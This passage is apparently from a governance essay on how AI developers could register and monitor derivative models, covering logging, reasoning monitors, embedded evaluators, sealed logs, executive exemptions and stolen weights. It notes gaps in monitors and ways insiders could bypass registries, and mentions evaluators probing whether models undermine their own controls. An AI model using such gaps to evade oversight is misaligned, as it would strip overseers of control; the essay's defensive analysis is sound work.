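The framework's logging concerns access to weights, though, and people can use a model without accessing its weights. The framework addresses derivatives only indirectly. For models covered by the EU's rules, OpenAI will update its report if further training materially changes what a model can do. The framework's risk assessments apply to models released outside the company, and to internal ones only in some cases.

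A policy from August 2026 comes closer to covering derivatives. After a security incident and early signs that a new model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced more monitoring of models' reasoning. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, this monitoring covers every use of Astra and all training and testing with tools for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol.

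The threshold of "Sol level or above" is based on capability, so it would cover any quantized copy or distilled student that was capable enough, whatever its name and however staff had made it. Someone still has to measure the model first, and an average score could miss a specialised student. The monitors also look mainly for models that misbehave, so they might not report a model that faithfully helps a dishonest executive.

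In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Models in research run in contained environments. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that models train without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff. A fine-tune that a few researchers query on the research cluster might never make that move and so never get the review.

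In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should eventually have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be as thorough as aviation safety cases, but the company calls this an aspiration.

| Measure | Status | Are derivatives included? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's "eyes on everything" records | Goal for 1 January 2027 | Not named |
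| Anthropic's safeguards against insiders up to the chief executive | Recommendation, and a commitment if Anthropic is clearly ahead | Mentions unauthorised modification |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Commitment in a voluntary policy | Internal ones only if they add significant risk of certain kinds |
| Anthropic's signing of internal token traffic | Done | Not named |
| OpenAI's logging of access to weights | Described as current practice, in a framework it must follow | Not named |
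| OpenAI's Control Room | In use for frontier research jobs | Not named |
| OpenAI's monitoring of models at Sol level or above | In use | Yes, if capable enough |
| OpenAI's safety cases for training | Aspiration | Not named |

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators working inside a company could check whether its registry is complete. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release, misses risks from earlier versions that staff are already using. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model is running. An auditor of derivatives would similarly have to check whether monitoring covers every place where a derivative is running.

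In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, during training, testing and internal use. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which would help readers tell whether it found nothing or wasn't allowed to look.

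Transluce's assignment is shorter. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Both this assignment and Apollo's examine what models do rather than what staff do with them. Apollo's team may well come across unlogged copies while studying internal use, but it isn't assigned to look for them.

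OpenAI's programme is also narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that Altman had pledged access equal to an employee's. Many safety researchers made the same complaint to NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Altman's pledge followed a similar one by Anthropic, which announced in October that it had given six people from METR access much like an employee's. Such access sounds better suited to checking a registry, because someone who can look around may find a model that nobody mentioned. But an evaluator with a typical employee's access still couldn't see a project that a chief executive had restricted to five people. An agreement that covered derivatives would have to give evaluators the full registry,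 the list of jobs on each machine and the right to ask about any file, including those in restricted projects.

### Too many checkpoints

Registering every checkpoint would take little storage or extra time, even for a large developer that saves a great many. If a company saved 200,000 checkpoints a year and each entry took up two kilobytes, the registry would grow by 400 megabytes a year. Calculating a digest for a one-terabyte file takes about eight minutes at two gigabytes a second, and the storage system can do it while saving the file. Staff never run most checkpoints, so most would never produce an entry in the usage log.

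Reinforcement learning produces more text than people do. A run that generated ten trillion tokens would add about 40 terabytes to the log. At a typical cloud price of about $20 per terabyte a month, storing it would cost $800 a month, which is trivial next to the cost of the run.

Having AI read everything takes much more computing than recording it. OpenAI says its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, according to The Next Web, but hasn't said what share of its total computing it monitors. A developer could reasonably record everything but use AI to read only part of it, starting with requests that people typed and models with the fewest guardrails.

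How much the system burdens researchers depends mostly on how well it works. Automatic registration should take none of their time. But if the registry wrongly rejects a file just before a deadline, they will want a way around it, and their managers will be tempted to provide one. A safer fallback is to let the file run under a temporary entry, with full logging, while someone fixes the error.

### Confidential work

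Complete logs would contain trade secrets, unfixed security flaws and conversations that staff expected to be private, and some of this is hard to avoid recording. For example, an employee might use an internal model to draft a complaint about the company's leaders, who shouldn't be able to read it.

Outside testers have a stronger claim to privacy. Samwald and colleagues say that developers must not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of independent evaluators' tests without express permission, because a developer that knew the questions could prepare its model for them. A rule that every use be logged in the ordinary way would conflict with this restriction.

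Encryption can reduce both problems. Reviewers would normally see only who used which model, when, and how much. To read the text, they would have to state a reason and get two keyholders to agree, at least one of them from outside the company. Evaluators could hold the key to their own entries and open them only if an investigator asked.

But sealed logs are less effective. A reviewer can see from the outside that someone used a model for 300 hours, but not that they spent those hours on a ministry's network. An AI could read the text inside a protected system and pass on only what looked suspicious, but the AI would also need protection from tampering.

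Developers also have to decide how long to keep the text. Samwald and colleagues observe that information about the causes of an incident is often scattered and may be gone by the time the company learns of the incident. They ask developers to keep incident records for at least five years. Keeping every conversation that long would help investigators but would also expose more data to theft. Anthropic is changing how it retains data for certain future models, for safety reasons, but decided in May 2026 not to set a public deadline.

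### Executives who can order exemptions

A chief executive could tell staff to exempt a model, and most would probably comply. Requiring several approvals helps only if the approvers are independent. Suppose each of three people has a 20% chance of going along with an improper request. If they decide independently, the chance that all three agree is 0.8%. If they all report to the person asking and expect to be fired for refusing, the chance could be close to 20% or well above it.

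At least one approver should therefore work outside the company, and the chief executive shouldn't be able to choose or dismiss that person. Exemptions should expire after a few weeks and appear in the registry, where the board and auditors can see them. In an emergency, an executive could use a model immediately, but the system would still log that use and notify the outside approver.

Anthropic's existing procedures show how easy it is to leave out the person at the top. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff can report violations anonymously. If a report concerns the officer in charge of the policy, at least one recipient must be a board member, but the same clause has no equivalent rule for reports about the chief executive.

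No registry can prevent a determined executive from ordering engineers to build a separate system without logs. But asking them to build a second system hidden from the auditors is much harder to explain than asking them to use a fine-tune that happens to be unlisted, and more people have to hear the request. A registry is therefore useful even if plotters can eventually get past it, because it forces them to recruit more helpers.

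### Copies that have already left

A new registry won't include copies taken before it started. To find those, the developer can start by searching its own storage for large weight files, running provenance tests on whatever it finds, and letting staff register forgotten copies without punishment. Most will have been made innocently, and people are more likely to report an old fine-tune if doing so isn't treated as admitting wrongdoing.

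The developer has weaker options for copies outside the company. If the weights were encrypted when they were stolen, it can withdraw the key. If they weren't, the copy will work indefinitely on any suitable machine, and its use won't appear in the developer's log. Cloud companies and government customers may also hold copies lawfully. The developer can require them by contract to register derivatives and keep logs, but it would have to trust them or send someone to check.

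Reporting the loss at least lets others prepare. Under the EU Code, developers have five days to report a serious security breach, including the removal of a model's weights, after learning that their model was involved. If open-weight models catch up with a newly sold model in four to seven months, as recent estimates suggest, a missing copy will give its holder a large advantage for months rather than years. But the holder could spend those months fine-tuning the copy or using it to train a student model, and those derivatives wouldn't be in the registry either.
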